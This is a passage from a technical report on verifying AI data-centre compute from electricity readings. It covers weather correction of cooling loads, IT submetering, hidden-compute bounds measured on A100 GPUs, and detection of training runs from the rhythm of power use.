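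| Logs of water temperatures, evaporative cooling and thermal storage | Cooling power can change while the weather stays the same |
| Records of curtailment and chip power caps | The IT load may follow the weather |
| Dates of changes to computing or cooling equipment | An earlier baseline may no longer apply |

The baseline period has to cover a wide enough range of weather. EVO recommends a full operating cycle, from the highest energy use to the lowest, and asks auditors to include only periods for which they know the relevant facts about the facility. Power TakeOff recommends at least 12 months of monthly data, and ideally 24 to 36 if the facility is stable. An AI data centre may install many new chips within a year, so a long baseline could include data from before much of its current hardware was installed. Shortening the baseline to avoid this might leave it with no hot weather.

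Power TakeOff also warns that hourly models can work poorly because buildings respond slowly to temperature. A data centre's cooling usually responds to changes in IT load within minutes, so hourly readings should be less of a problem there unless the site stores chilled water.

Much of this information has to come from the operator, who could overstate the site's cooling needs to hide undeclared computing. The verifier could check the declared COP with a meter on the cooling plant. If that meter read 25 MW on a hot day, the IT load would be 133 − 8 − 25 = 100 MW, and the verifier wouldn't need the COP. The meter would have to cover every chiller, pump and fan outside the IT feed.

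### Measuring the IT load directly

A submeter on the IT feed avoids most of these calculations because it leaves out the cooling plant. Its reading stays at about 100 MW whether the whole site draws 120.5 or 133 MW. EVO makes a similar distinction in the IPMVP, advising auditors to use the main meters to assess a whole facility, but to draw the measurement boundary around particular equipment to verify savings from that equipment. ASHRAE's (2023) guide to Guideline 14 describes examples of both approaches.

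EPA's ENERGY STAR program shows that such metering is practical. EPA requires operators to submit 12 months of IT energy data, normally measured at the output of the site's UPS batteries. Of the 120 data centres that gave EPA complete data, 108 measured IT energy at the UPS output. Only 35% of the sites in the survey could provide readings from the power distribution units, which are closer to the racks, but EPA found that losses between the two points were small. EPA also states that vendors can install a submeter without shutting down the system.

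But EPA's rules are not strict enough for checking compute. Operators have to subtract cooling and other non-IT equipment from the UPS reading only if it makes up more than 10% of the load. At the illustrative site, nearly 10 MW of a 100 MW reading could be cooling, a larger error than the one from using the wrong COP in the earlier example. A verifier would need to trace the circuits and subtract all significant non-IT loads.

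Trellis reports that the Green Grid, an industry group, defined four increasingly accurate categories of PUE measurement. The least accurate uses peak load at the UPS output over 12 months. Peak load doesn't measure how much energy a site used, so EPA requires readings in kilowatt-hours instead of kilowatts.

Even a good submeter counts the extra power that chips and server fans use when they get hotter. It can also miss computers connected to another circuit, which the verifier can check for using the site's main meter. If a submeter read 90 MW on a hot day, that load plus the expected cooling and losses would total 120.5 MW. If the main meter read 133 MW, the verifier would have to find out what was using the other 12.5 MW.

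A good weather correction requires access to the site, as submetering does, because it needs measurements of the cooling system and detailed operating records. If the verifier can get these, installing a submeter is probably easier and gives the operator fewer assumptions to dispute. The correction is most useful when no submeter was in place, such as for readings from before an agreement took effect.

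### What the errors are worth in FLOP

At the illustrative site's rate of 2.9×10¹¹ FLOP per joule, each megawatt of IT load sustained for 90 days corresponds to about 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP. The effect of an error therefore depends on whether it lasts the whole period.

A bias is an error that stays in the same direction. Assuming a COP of 4 when the true value is 5 makes the estimate 4 MW too low on every hot day, so collecting more readings doesn't reduce the error. Over 90 hot days, the uncounted computation adds up to 8.9×10²⁴ FLOP.

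Random errors partly cancel. Suppose the daily estimates of IT load have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 MW. If the errors on different days were independent, the standard error of the 90-day average would be 2/√90, or 0.21 MW. Weather tends to persist, however, so a day when the model overestimates the IT load is likely to be followed by another. If the correlation between the errors on successive days is 0.7 and fades steadily over longer gaps, the standard error is approximately:

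(2 / √90) × √((1 + 0.7) / (1 − 0.7)) = 0.5 MW

The 90 days of readings are then about as informative as 16 independent ones. Even so, an average error of 0.5 MW corresponds to only 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the error from using the wrong COP.

The table compares these errors with others from this section. The submeter's calibration error of 0.5% is an assumption.

| Source of error | Average error | FLOP over 90 days |
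|---|---|---|
| Counting all 12.5 MW of extra cooling as computing | 12.5 MW | 2.8×10²⁵ |
| Leaving 10 MW of cooling in the UPS reading | 10 MW | 2.2×10²⁵ |
| Subtracting a fixed 12.5 MW at half load | 5.6 MW | 1.2×10²⁵ |
| Assuming a COP of 4 instead of 5 | 4 MW | 8.9×10²⁴ |
| Random daily errors of 2 MW | 0.5 MW | 1.1×10²⁴ |
| Submeter calibration error of 0.5% | 0.5 MW | 1.1×10²⁴ |

The whole site can perform about 2.2×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, an error of 8.9×10²⁴ FLOP matters only if the total is within about 9% of the threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same error is almost as large as the threshold, so the verifier couldn't rule out an undeclared run of nearly that size.

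Over a longer period, bias matters more relative to random error. Over 360 days, the random error in total FLOP would double, to about 2.2×10²⁴, while a constant 4 MW bias would quadruple the error it causes, to 3.6×10²⁵. Errors also grow with the size of the site. At a site with an IT load of 1 GW and the same cooling efficiency, assuming a COP of 4 instead of 5 would make the estimated IT load 40 MW too low, which is equivalent to 8.9×10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days.

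## How much computation a known amount of energy can hide

Even if a submeter measures the computers' energy use exactly, the verifier still has to convert it into a number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a facility's power consumption as a coarse proxy for its computing. Kimpson and colleagues ask in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how coarse that proxy is when the operator is trying to hide work.

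They express the answer as a hidden-compute bound, β, which is an upper limit on the undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the machine could have done undeclared work equal to at most a tenth of that capacity over the same period. They derived a general formula for β and measured its inputs on the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100.

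### Why one energy total fits many workloads

The formula starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the total power, F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, which on a single card is mostly leakage current and other power the card draws whether or not the chip is computing. Energy per operation is usually measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

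Suppose a card draws 300 W, of which 80 W is overhead. The remaining 220 W is enough for 2.0×10¹⁴ operations per second at 1.10 pJ each, or half as many at 2.19 pJ. Both workloads produce the same meter reading, so the verifier can't tell from the reading which one ran.

Recording the power from moment to moment doesn't remove this ambiguity, because r and P₀ can change from moment to moment too. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use only the total energy over a period. They suggest that limits on how quickly a chip can change its power and clock speed might let a verifier learn more from the full record, but they don't model this.

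Energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and some operations cause much more switching than others. The table shows how much each of four factors can change energy per operation on the A100.

| Factor | Reason | Highest cost relative to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 times |
| Data values | More transistors switch when more bits change | 1.88 times |
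| Location of the data | Fetching data from more distant memory takes more energy | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 times (estimated) |

The first three figures come from repeated matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, run with 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for 8-bit integers to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The effect of data location would probably be larger in work that moves more data per operation. The researchers could not set the cluster's clock speed, which determines the voltage, so they estimated the last figure from device physics.

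*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect of data values in an independent test on the A100. The chip drew about 239 W when every element of each input matrix had the same value, and 398 W when the elements were random. It also ran about 4% slower on the random data. These figures imply that energy per operation, including overhead, rose from about 12 to 21 pJ. Both values are higher than those of Kimpson and colleagues, mainly because the test used 64-bit numbers.

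Ordinary software improvements also change how much computation a chip can do with a given amount of energy. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied the newer B200, which often reaches its power limit of about 1,000 W during large matrix multiplications and slows its clock to stay within it. They wrote a program that did one such multiplication with 5.6% less energy than the best version in Nvidia's library, mainly by moving less data around the chip. Because the power limit stayed the same, the saving made the program 5.19% faster. A meter would show about 1,000 W for either program, although the new one performs more operations per second.

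With a cooperative operator and ordinary software, the conversion between energy and computation can still be fairly accurate. When Liu and colleagues assumed a fixed energy per FLOP on the B200, their energy predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at most. Their own model, which uses detailed counts of the chip's activity, had an average error of 0.69%. Newkirk and colleagues predicted the training energy of whole H100 nodes from the number of FLOP with an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for methods based on the manufacturer's power ratings.

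Those results don't apply when an operator is hiding work. The detailed activity counts come from the chip, which the operator controls, and none of the tested programs was designed to mislead a meter. The operator can also influence all four factors in the table. A verifier therefore needs the full range of possible values, because an average from honest operators' workloads could be badly wrong.

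### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. The verifier can't confirm the second assumption from the meter, so it would have to use another method, such as re-running part of the work or checking a cryptographic proof.

The declaration also has to count the operations used to recalculate intermediate results, or honest work would look like undeclared computing. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recalculation raises a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.5×10²⁵ executed operations.

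Over a period of length T, the total energy E has three parts:

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀

C_d and C_u are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are their average energies per operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows E and C_d, but only a range for each of r_d and E₀.

A reading is suspicious only if it exceeds the most energy that the declared work and the overhead could have used. In the worst case for the verifier, both were actually at the bottom of their ranges. The difference between the top and the bottom is then available for undeclared work:

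C_u ≤ ((r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE₀) / r_u

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible energies per declared operation, and ΔE₀ is the width of the range for overhead energy. For r_u, the verifier has to use the lowest possible energy per undeclared operation, because the less energy each operation uses, the more operations a given amount of energy can power.

To express this limit as a share of the machine's capacity, both sides are divided by C_max, the number of operations the machine could perform in the declared format at its peak rate, F_max, over the whole period. The energy limit is then s × h + b, where:

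- h = C_d / C_max, the share of capacity that the declared work uses
- s = (r_max − r_min) / r_u, the uncertainty about the energy per declared operation, relative to the energy of an undeclared one
- b = ΔP₀ / (r_u × F_max), the undeclared work that uncertainty about overhead could hide, with ΔP₀ as the width of the range for overhead power

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more energy whose use is uncertain.

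Undeclared work also has to fit in the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h remains. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is (1 − h) × γ. The A100's published peak rate is 3.12×10¹⁴ operations per second in fp16 (16-bit floating point) and twice that in int8 (8-bit integers), so γ is 2 when the declared work uses fp16 and the undeclared work uses int8.

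For any value of h, β is the smaller of the two limits. As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, so β is greatest where they meet:

s × h + b = (1 − h) × γ

Solving for h gives h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ), and putting that value into either limit gives the worst case:

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

This holds as long as b is less than γ. If b is larger, uncertainty about the overhead could hide any amount of work the machine can do, and β* equals γ.

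Without a power meter, a verifier would have only the capacity limit. This limit is the basis of what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, which compares the total of declared and verified work with what the chips could have done. Power readings improve on that method only when the energy limit is lower than the capacity limit.

### Measurements on the A100

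The table lists the values that Kimpson and colleagues put into the formula for declared fp16 work and undeclared int8 work.

| Input | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared fp16 operation | r_min to r_max | 1.10–2.19 pJ |
| Lowest energy per undeclared int8 operation | r_u | 0.51 pJ |
| Width of the overhead range | ΔP₀ | 41.2 W |
| Peak fp16 rate | F_max | 3.12×10¹⁴ per second |
| Peak int8 rate relative to fp16 | γ | 2 |

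The fp16 range comes from the matrix multiplications already described. It is much narrower than the range across all formats because Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier can confirm which format the declared work used. The illustrative site's figure of 3.5 pJ per FLOP is above the whole fp16 range, even though its H100s are newer, because the figure includes the power used by servers and network equipment and the site's chips run well below their peak rate.

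To find the lowest energy per int8 operation, the researchers added increasing amounts of int8 work to a fixed amount of fp16 work and measured how much the total energy rose. It rose by 0.53 pJ per added operation, and they used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure 0.26 pJ higher, because it would have included power that the card draws even without the int8 work.

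The int8 operations multiplied zeros, so they did no useful computation. Using such a low figure for energy per operation raises the bound, which makes it less likely to understate how much computation an operator could hide.

To estimate the overhead, the researchers took 25 power readings from an idle card in several states. Power was lowest, at 62.9 W, before any software had used the card, and highest, at 96.2 W, just after a heavy workload. Allowing for a 5% sensor error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W. Most of this 41.2 W spread is therefore real variation between idle states, and the sensor allowance adds less than 8 W.

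With these values, the formula gives:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 / (0.51×10⁻¹² × 3.12×10¹⁴) = 0.26
- β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the card's fp16 capacity.

### What a bound above one means

β* can reach 1.16 without the card exceeding its physical capacity because the bound is measured in units of fp16 capacity, while the undeclared operations are int8, which the card runs twice as fast. If declared work takes 42% of the period, the card can use the other 58% to perform 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times as many int8 operations as it could perform fp16 operations in the whole period.

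At that point the power reading excludes none of the undeclared work that would fit on the card. The reading is more useful when the operator declares little work. If h is 0.1, the capacity limit is 1.8 but the energy limit is only 0.47, so the reading rules out about three quarters of what the card could otherwise do. Above 42%, the capacity limit is the lower one, so the reading doesn't tighten the bound.

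Training runs often operate close to the worst case. Meta trained Llama 3 405B at 41% of the peak rate, though on H100s. A run at 41% of peak typically occupies its chips nearly all the time, because they spend some of that time waiting for data or working below full speed. But the formula assumes that the declared work could have run at the peak rate and left the chips free for the rest of the period, so it probably overstates the room for undeclared work.

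Kimpson and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption by replacing the published peak rates with the highest rates their own programs achieved. The int8 programs were only 1.25 times as fast as the fp16 ones, and β* fell from 1.16 to 0.91. They kept 1.16 as the main result because a more skilled operator might get closer to the published rates.

The bound also assumes that declared energy, overhead and undeclared energy all take the values that hide the most work, which may not be possible at the same time. A practical test showed that a power reading can miss undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of a card's capacity. If the measurements represent the chip well, the true worst case for an A100 with a checked number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is too large for a power meter to serve as the only check on an operator.

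The range could differ on newer chips, which offer more number formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 3.85×10¹⁵ operations per second on the B200 in an 8-bit floating-point format and 7.70×10¹⁵ in a 4-bit one. If 16-bit work runs at half the 8-bit speed, γ is 4 when undeclared 4-bit work runs alongside declared 16-bit work. With the A100's other values unchanged, β* would rise from 1.16 to 1.56. The B200's energy per operation would also differ, and nobody has published all the measurements needed to calculate its bound.

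### Checks that lower the bound

A verifier with information beyond the power reading can narrow the ranges in the formula. Kimpson and colleagues add several checks and assumptions, each building on those before it.

| Added check or assumption | β* | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format checked | 1.16 | Separate proof that the declared work ran in that format |
| Clock speed and data location observed | No figure | Technology that is not deployable today |
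| Declared work re-run | 0.34 | The previous check, and closely matched hardware |
| Undeclared work resembles a measured language-model workload | 0.071 | An assumption about what the operator is hiding |
| Card active throughout the period | 0.059 | An assumption about the card's overhead |

The clock check matters because a chip's voltage depends on its clock speed. The verifier could learn the speed if the chip reported it in a tamper-proof way, if the data centre locked it by policy, or if an outside sensor picked it up from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods is ready for use, and the researchers couldn't measure the effect of voltage, so they give no figure for this step.

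The verifier can measure energy per operation directly by re-running the declared work on trusted hardware. This reduces the uncertainty from 1.09 pJ to the difference in energy per operation between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume this difference is 0.05 pJ, which lowers s from 2.14 to about 0.10 and β* to 0.34.

The assumption has some support, since the energy figures for three more A100s differed by only 2–3%. If the verifier had to use a different kind of chip, the difference might be 0.2 pJ, which would raise β* to 0.54. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) found that even within large clusters of the same GPU model, performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. The study measured speed, not energy per operation, but it suggests that a few cards may not represent a whole cluster.

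Re-running the work achieves little if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed at which it originally ran. The energy per operation on the operator's chips could then differ from the verifier's by a factor of up to about 1.5 in either direction, so β* stays near 1. Current technology therefore can't achieve the figure of 0.34 or the lower figures that build on it.

The next estimate is based on the energy used for more useful work than multiplying zeros. The researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on real text, mostly with int8 arithmetic. In the more energy-efficient of two configurations, each added operation used at least 2.53 pJ, about five times the earlier floor of 0.51 pJ. The same amount of unexplained energy could then hide only about a fifth as many operations, and β* falls to 0.071.

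Applying the figure of 2.53 pJ per operation to the undeclared work is an assumption that the verifier has no direct way to check. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that it is a minimum for all useful computation. An operator running a different model, or the same one with more efficient software, might use less energy per operation.

The last step raises the bottom of the overhead range from 59.8 to 69.7 W, because a card working throughout the period can't have the low overhead of one that no software has started to use. This reduces the width of the range to 31.3 W and β* to 0.059. Most of what remains comes from uncertainty about overhead. Measuring overhead directly with a trusted on-site sensor would reduce β* to 0.030.

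A verifier concerned only about secret training need not assume a particular workload. It may be reasonable to suppose instead that the undeclared work uses fp16, since Kimpson and colleagues consider int8 unsuitable for training a frontier model. The floor then rises to 0.76 pJ and γ falls to 1, so β* is 0.66 with a checked format and 0.23 once the verifier has re-run the declared work.

That assumption is less reliable for newer chips, which can train partly in 8-bit floating-point formats. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes software that does part of the calculation in an 8-bit format and converts the results to 16 bits for another part. Mixing formats also complicates the first check in the table, because the verifier would have to confirm how much of the declared work ran in each format.

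### From one card to many

All these figures are for a single card, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for a whole data centre. Such a bound is difficult to set partly because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among the cards.

Suppose two A100s together use 42% of their combined fp16 capacity for declared work. If each runs at 42%, the bound is 1.16 per card. If one runs at 84% and the other does no declared work, metering each card separately would lower the average bound to 0.29, because the busy card would have little time left for undeclared work and overhead could explain only a little energy use on the other. A single meter covering both cards would raise the bound back to 1.16, because uncertainty about the busy card's energy use could hide work on the other. Metering smaller groups of equipment can therefore tighten the bound even if each meter is no more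 accurate.

A rough scaling shows what the bounds mean for a compute threshold. At its peak fp16 rate, a cluster of 10,000 A100s could perform 2.4×10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If every card had the same bound, the undeclared work that a power reading couldn't exclude would be:

- 2.8×10²⁵ operations with a checked number format
- 8.2×10²⁴ after re-running the declared work
- 1.4×10²⁴ with every check and assumption in place

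The second reading could rule out a secret run above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the first couldn't. This counts each int8 operation as equal to an fp16 one, although they may not be equally useful for training.

### How weather changes the bound

The on-chip readings behind these bounds exclude cooling. When electricity is metered at the site boundary, any cooling power that the verifier can't account for widens the overhead range. The calculation below extends the formula of Kimpson and colleagues to illustrate the size of this effect, but it is not one of their results.

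The A100 has a rated power of 400 W. At the illustrative site, removing the heat from one card takes 50 W of electricity in cool weather, when the COP is 8, and 100 W in hot weather, when it is 4. If the verifier can't tell which COP applies, 50 W per card remains unexplained. Correcting for weather reduces this to 20 W if the verifier still can't tell whether the COP is 4 or 5. Adding each of these amounts to ΔP₀ gives the following values of β*.

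| Checks in place | Cooling fully known | 20 W per card unexplained | 50 W per card unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and checked number format | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Declared work re-run | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Every check and assumption | 0.059 | 0.084 | 0.12 |

With only a meter and a checked format, 50 W of unexplained cooling raises the bound on hidden computation by 13%. The increase is small because uncertainty about the energy per operation is already so large that the card has little spare time to use the extra energy. The same 50 W raises the bound by 88% after the verifier has re-run the declared work, and doubles it when every check is in place.

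Weather correction therefore matters most after the verifier has reduced the larger uncertainties. For the cluster of 10,000 A100s, re-running the declared work reduced the possible undeclared work to 8.2×10²⁴ operations in 90 days, below a threshold of 10²⁵. With 50 W per card unexplained, the figure rises to 1.6×10²⁵, and the verifier can no longer rule out a run above the threshold. Even the remaining 20 W per card puts the figure slightly above the threshold, at 1.1×10²⁵. A submeter on the IT feed would avoid most of this problem.

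The table slightly overstates the effect of weather, because undeclared work needs cooling too. With a COP of 8, each joule of undeclared computing adds 1.125 joules to the reading at the site boundary, so 50 W of unexplained power could cover only 44 W of computing, with the rest going to cooling.

Allowing for this lowers the 50 W figures from 1.31 to 1.29, 0.64 to 0.61 and 0.12 to 0.11. The benefit is greater at a site with less efficient cooling. If the COP were 4, each joule of undeclared computing would add 1.25 joules to the reading, so 50 W could hide only 40 W of computing.

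## Recognising training from the pattern of power use

The fourth premise is that the timing of power use can show whether operations were used to train a model, which even an exact count of them can't show. Timing can show this because a large training run makes thousands of chips work and pause together.

### Why training has a rhythm

Developers usually train large models synchronously. Each accelerator processes its own share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The accelerators then combine their results over the network, update the weights and start the next batch. Each round is called an iteration, and no accelerator can begin the next one until the slowest has finished.

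Chips draw much more power while they calculate than while they wait for each other, so the site's load rises and falls once per iteration. The iteration cadence is the frequency of this cycle in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, so a run with two-second iterations has a cadence of 0.5 Hz.

*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth swings in power use, reports that big clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 667 watts per H100, as seen from the grid. At that rate, the combined power use of the illustrative site's 71,000 accelerators would swing by 47 MW.

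If the power swings of each eight-chip server were timed independently, most would cancel out and the site's total would typically vary by only about 0.5 MW. This is because the total swing grows in proportion to the number of servers when they are synchronised, but only with the square root of that number when they are independent.

Inference is usually closer to the second case. A server first processes the user's prompt in a short burst of high power, then generates the answer one token at a time at lower power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models each chip as switching between these two states and idling, and a site's demand depends on how closely the chips' switches coincide. Queries arrive at irregular times and differ in length, and servers working on different queries do not need to wait for each other.

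Some kinds of inference also have a rhythm. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. Fine-tuning produced the expected cycles, with a deeper drop whenever the software saved a copy of the model. But inference also produced cycles when the researchers kept a fixed number of queries running, because each group of queries started together and finished at about the same time, and then the next group began.

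### A detector that follows a moving line

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues look for the rhythm of training in the spectrum of the meter's readings, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak, or line.

A real cadence varies in frequency because overheating chips and congested network links can slow a run by tens of percent, for periods of tens of seconds to hours. A line that moves during the five minutes is spread over many frequencies in a spectrum of the whole period, and may no longer stand out. The researchers therefore adapted a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a line as it moves.

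1. Short spectra: the detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame it calculates the strength of the variation in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Contrast: it divides the strength in each bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A bin at the typical level scores 0, and one at 7.4 times that level scores 2.
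3. Best path: it searches for the path through the 36 frames with the highest total contrast, subtracting one point for every bin the path moves between frames.

The final score is:

V = (total contrast along the path − number of bins moved) / 36

There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but a standard technique called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

A steady line with a contrast of 2 in every frame scores V = 2. If the same line moved by one bin between consecutive frames, it would lose 35 points and score (72 − 35) / 36 = 1.03, which is still above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. In one simulated example of inference, the best path joined random peaks and scored 0.73.

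### Results on simulated power readings

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large training site, so they tested the detector on simulated ones. The training part of their simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) and is based on published studies of data-centre power. Each run has a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The chips compute for 55–80% of each iteration, and power falls by about 30% while they communicate.

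In the main test, one large training run accounted for 90% of the computing load's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The compliant site had the same smaller jobs but ran inference instead of the large training run. The researchers simulated 200 five-minute windows for each site and set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

The detector identified every training run when the cadence wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of runs at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a spectral line at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the cadence did not wander, but only 59% when it wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

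With 200 compliant windows, a false-alarm rate of 1% means two false alarms. The true rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

Some features of the simulation make detection harder than it might be in practice. Simulated power drops by 30%, much less than the 80–95% reported in *EasyRider*. The simulated inference also fluctuates as if the whole site were a single server, whereas the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel out.

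### The meter this requires

The table shows how the detection rate depended on the meter, again at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Readings per second | Time over which each reading averages | Training windows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 2 | None | Nearly all |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

To detect a 1 Hz cadence, the meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, each reading covers a complete cycle, so the high and low phases cancel out however often the meter reports.

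The minimum of two readings a second depends on the design of the meter. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a cadence correctly, so this rate works only for cadences up to 1 Hz. A faster cadence shows up as a false, slower one, which the detector can still find. But some meters filter out fast changes before sampling, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

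A billing meter that records totals every 15 minutes can't show any cycle shorter than half an hour. The retrofitted meters that Kimpson and colleagues expect would take about ten readings a second, which is fast enough to show shorter cycles.

The rhythm must also remain detectable after passing through the equipment between the chips and the meter. When the simulated power supply system removed 90–100% of the variation close to the rhythm's frequency, detection fell to 45–63% in the worst cases. Batteries and other smoothing equipment could have a similar effect, and an operator may have to install them to meet grid requirements. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the US utility Southern Company already limits a facility's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz.

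### Why weather hardly matters

Hot weather can raise the illustrative site's load by 12.5 MW, but only over hours. Even a cooling plant that cycled on and off every ten minutes would have a frequency of 0.0017 Hz, nearly 200 times lower than the lowest frequency the detector searches. The contrast step also compares each frequency only with others in the same 16 seconds, so a gradual rise in total power does not affect the result.

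A chiller that switches on suddenly affects a wide range of frequencies, but only briefly. Each frame overlaps the next by half, so the step in power falls in at most two of the 36 frames, too few to look like a persistent line.

Heat can still change the cadence, because hot chips may run more slowly. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that temperature changed the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training by 1–2% over a day. For a cadence of 0.9 Hz, that is less than 0.02 Hz, about a third of the width of one frequency bin. A verifier can therefore look for training without correcting for weather, even at a site where that correction is essential for estimating total computation.

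### From five minutes to a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a detector that makes a decision every five minutes. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms daily. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be 94%.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single test. For each one, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated compliant windows that scored at least as high. They convert it into a multiplier:

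e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplies these values together through the day and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. A typical compliant score (p = 0.5) multiplies the product by 0.71. A score that only 1% of compliant windows would match multiplies it by 5. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by 35, so two in succession would be enough for an alarm.

At a compliant site the multiplier averages 1, so the product does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever exceeds 1,000 is therefore at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms (0.15%), which is consistent with the 0.1% limit given the small number of alarms.

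The researchers also tested runs that an operator had tried to disguise. In the hardest case, the test still detected 87% of runs within a day. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. It isn't known whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

The guarantee assumes that a compliant site's windows are independent of each other and resemble the simulated ones. A real site might run the same unusual workload for weeks, which would cause clusters of false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from each facility's own readings, taken when it is known not to be training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had quantified false-positive rates for detecting training from power; there is now an estimate from simulation, but none yet from a real site.

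### Other loads with the same rhythm

To see which other loads could pass for training, Kimpson and colleagues used three more elaborate classifiers, each of which separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then gave the classifiers five simulated loads that trained nothing:

- a program that goes through every step of training but discards the change to the weights
- a program that calculates how the weights should change but never updates them
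- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that switches regularly between two levels
- inference on queries that arrive in regular bursts

All three classifiers labelled each of these as training at least 97% of the time. Any classifier will give two loads the same label if they produce the same power readings, so better software wouldn't solve the problem.

On an A100, the researchers measured a cycle of 0.31–0.45 Hz from the card's own power controller whenever the card's load varied. This should be less of a problem at a large site, because the controllers on different cards work independently and their cycles would mostly cancel.

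Bulk inference is probably a more common source of false alarms. An operator who runs a model on millions of test questions may keep a fixed number in progress, as in the measurements by Wang and colleagues. If each group of answers took two seconds, power use would rise and fall at 0.5 Hz, well inside the searched band. But the inference runs in that study used at most four GPUs, so they don't show whether thousands of servers would stay synchronised.

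A rule might allow fine-tuning, or any training run below a compute threshold. These permitted runs also produce regular patterns in power use, so detecting such a pattern doesn't show whether it came from a permitted run or a prohibited one.

A verifier could list the harmless regular fluctuations in each site's power use and discount any spectral line that matches one. Gravitational-wave researchers use such lists to discard signals from their own instruments. Compiling a list for a data centre would require access to its equipment. Until a list exists, an alarm is only a reason to ask what the site is running.

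### Where real training may differ from the simulation

Real training sites show strong rhythms in their power use. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) presents recordings of slow swings in demand during large-scale training, and notes that demand can also fluctuate faster, at 5–30 Hz, within the high-power phase. Ko and Zhu also cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. Nobody has yet published a test of the detector on recordings like these.

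One simulated pattern may not represent all training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found clear differences between the power profiles of Llama 2, a language model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Power varied over a wider range during the image generator's training, particularly during the pauses to evaluate the model.

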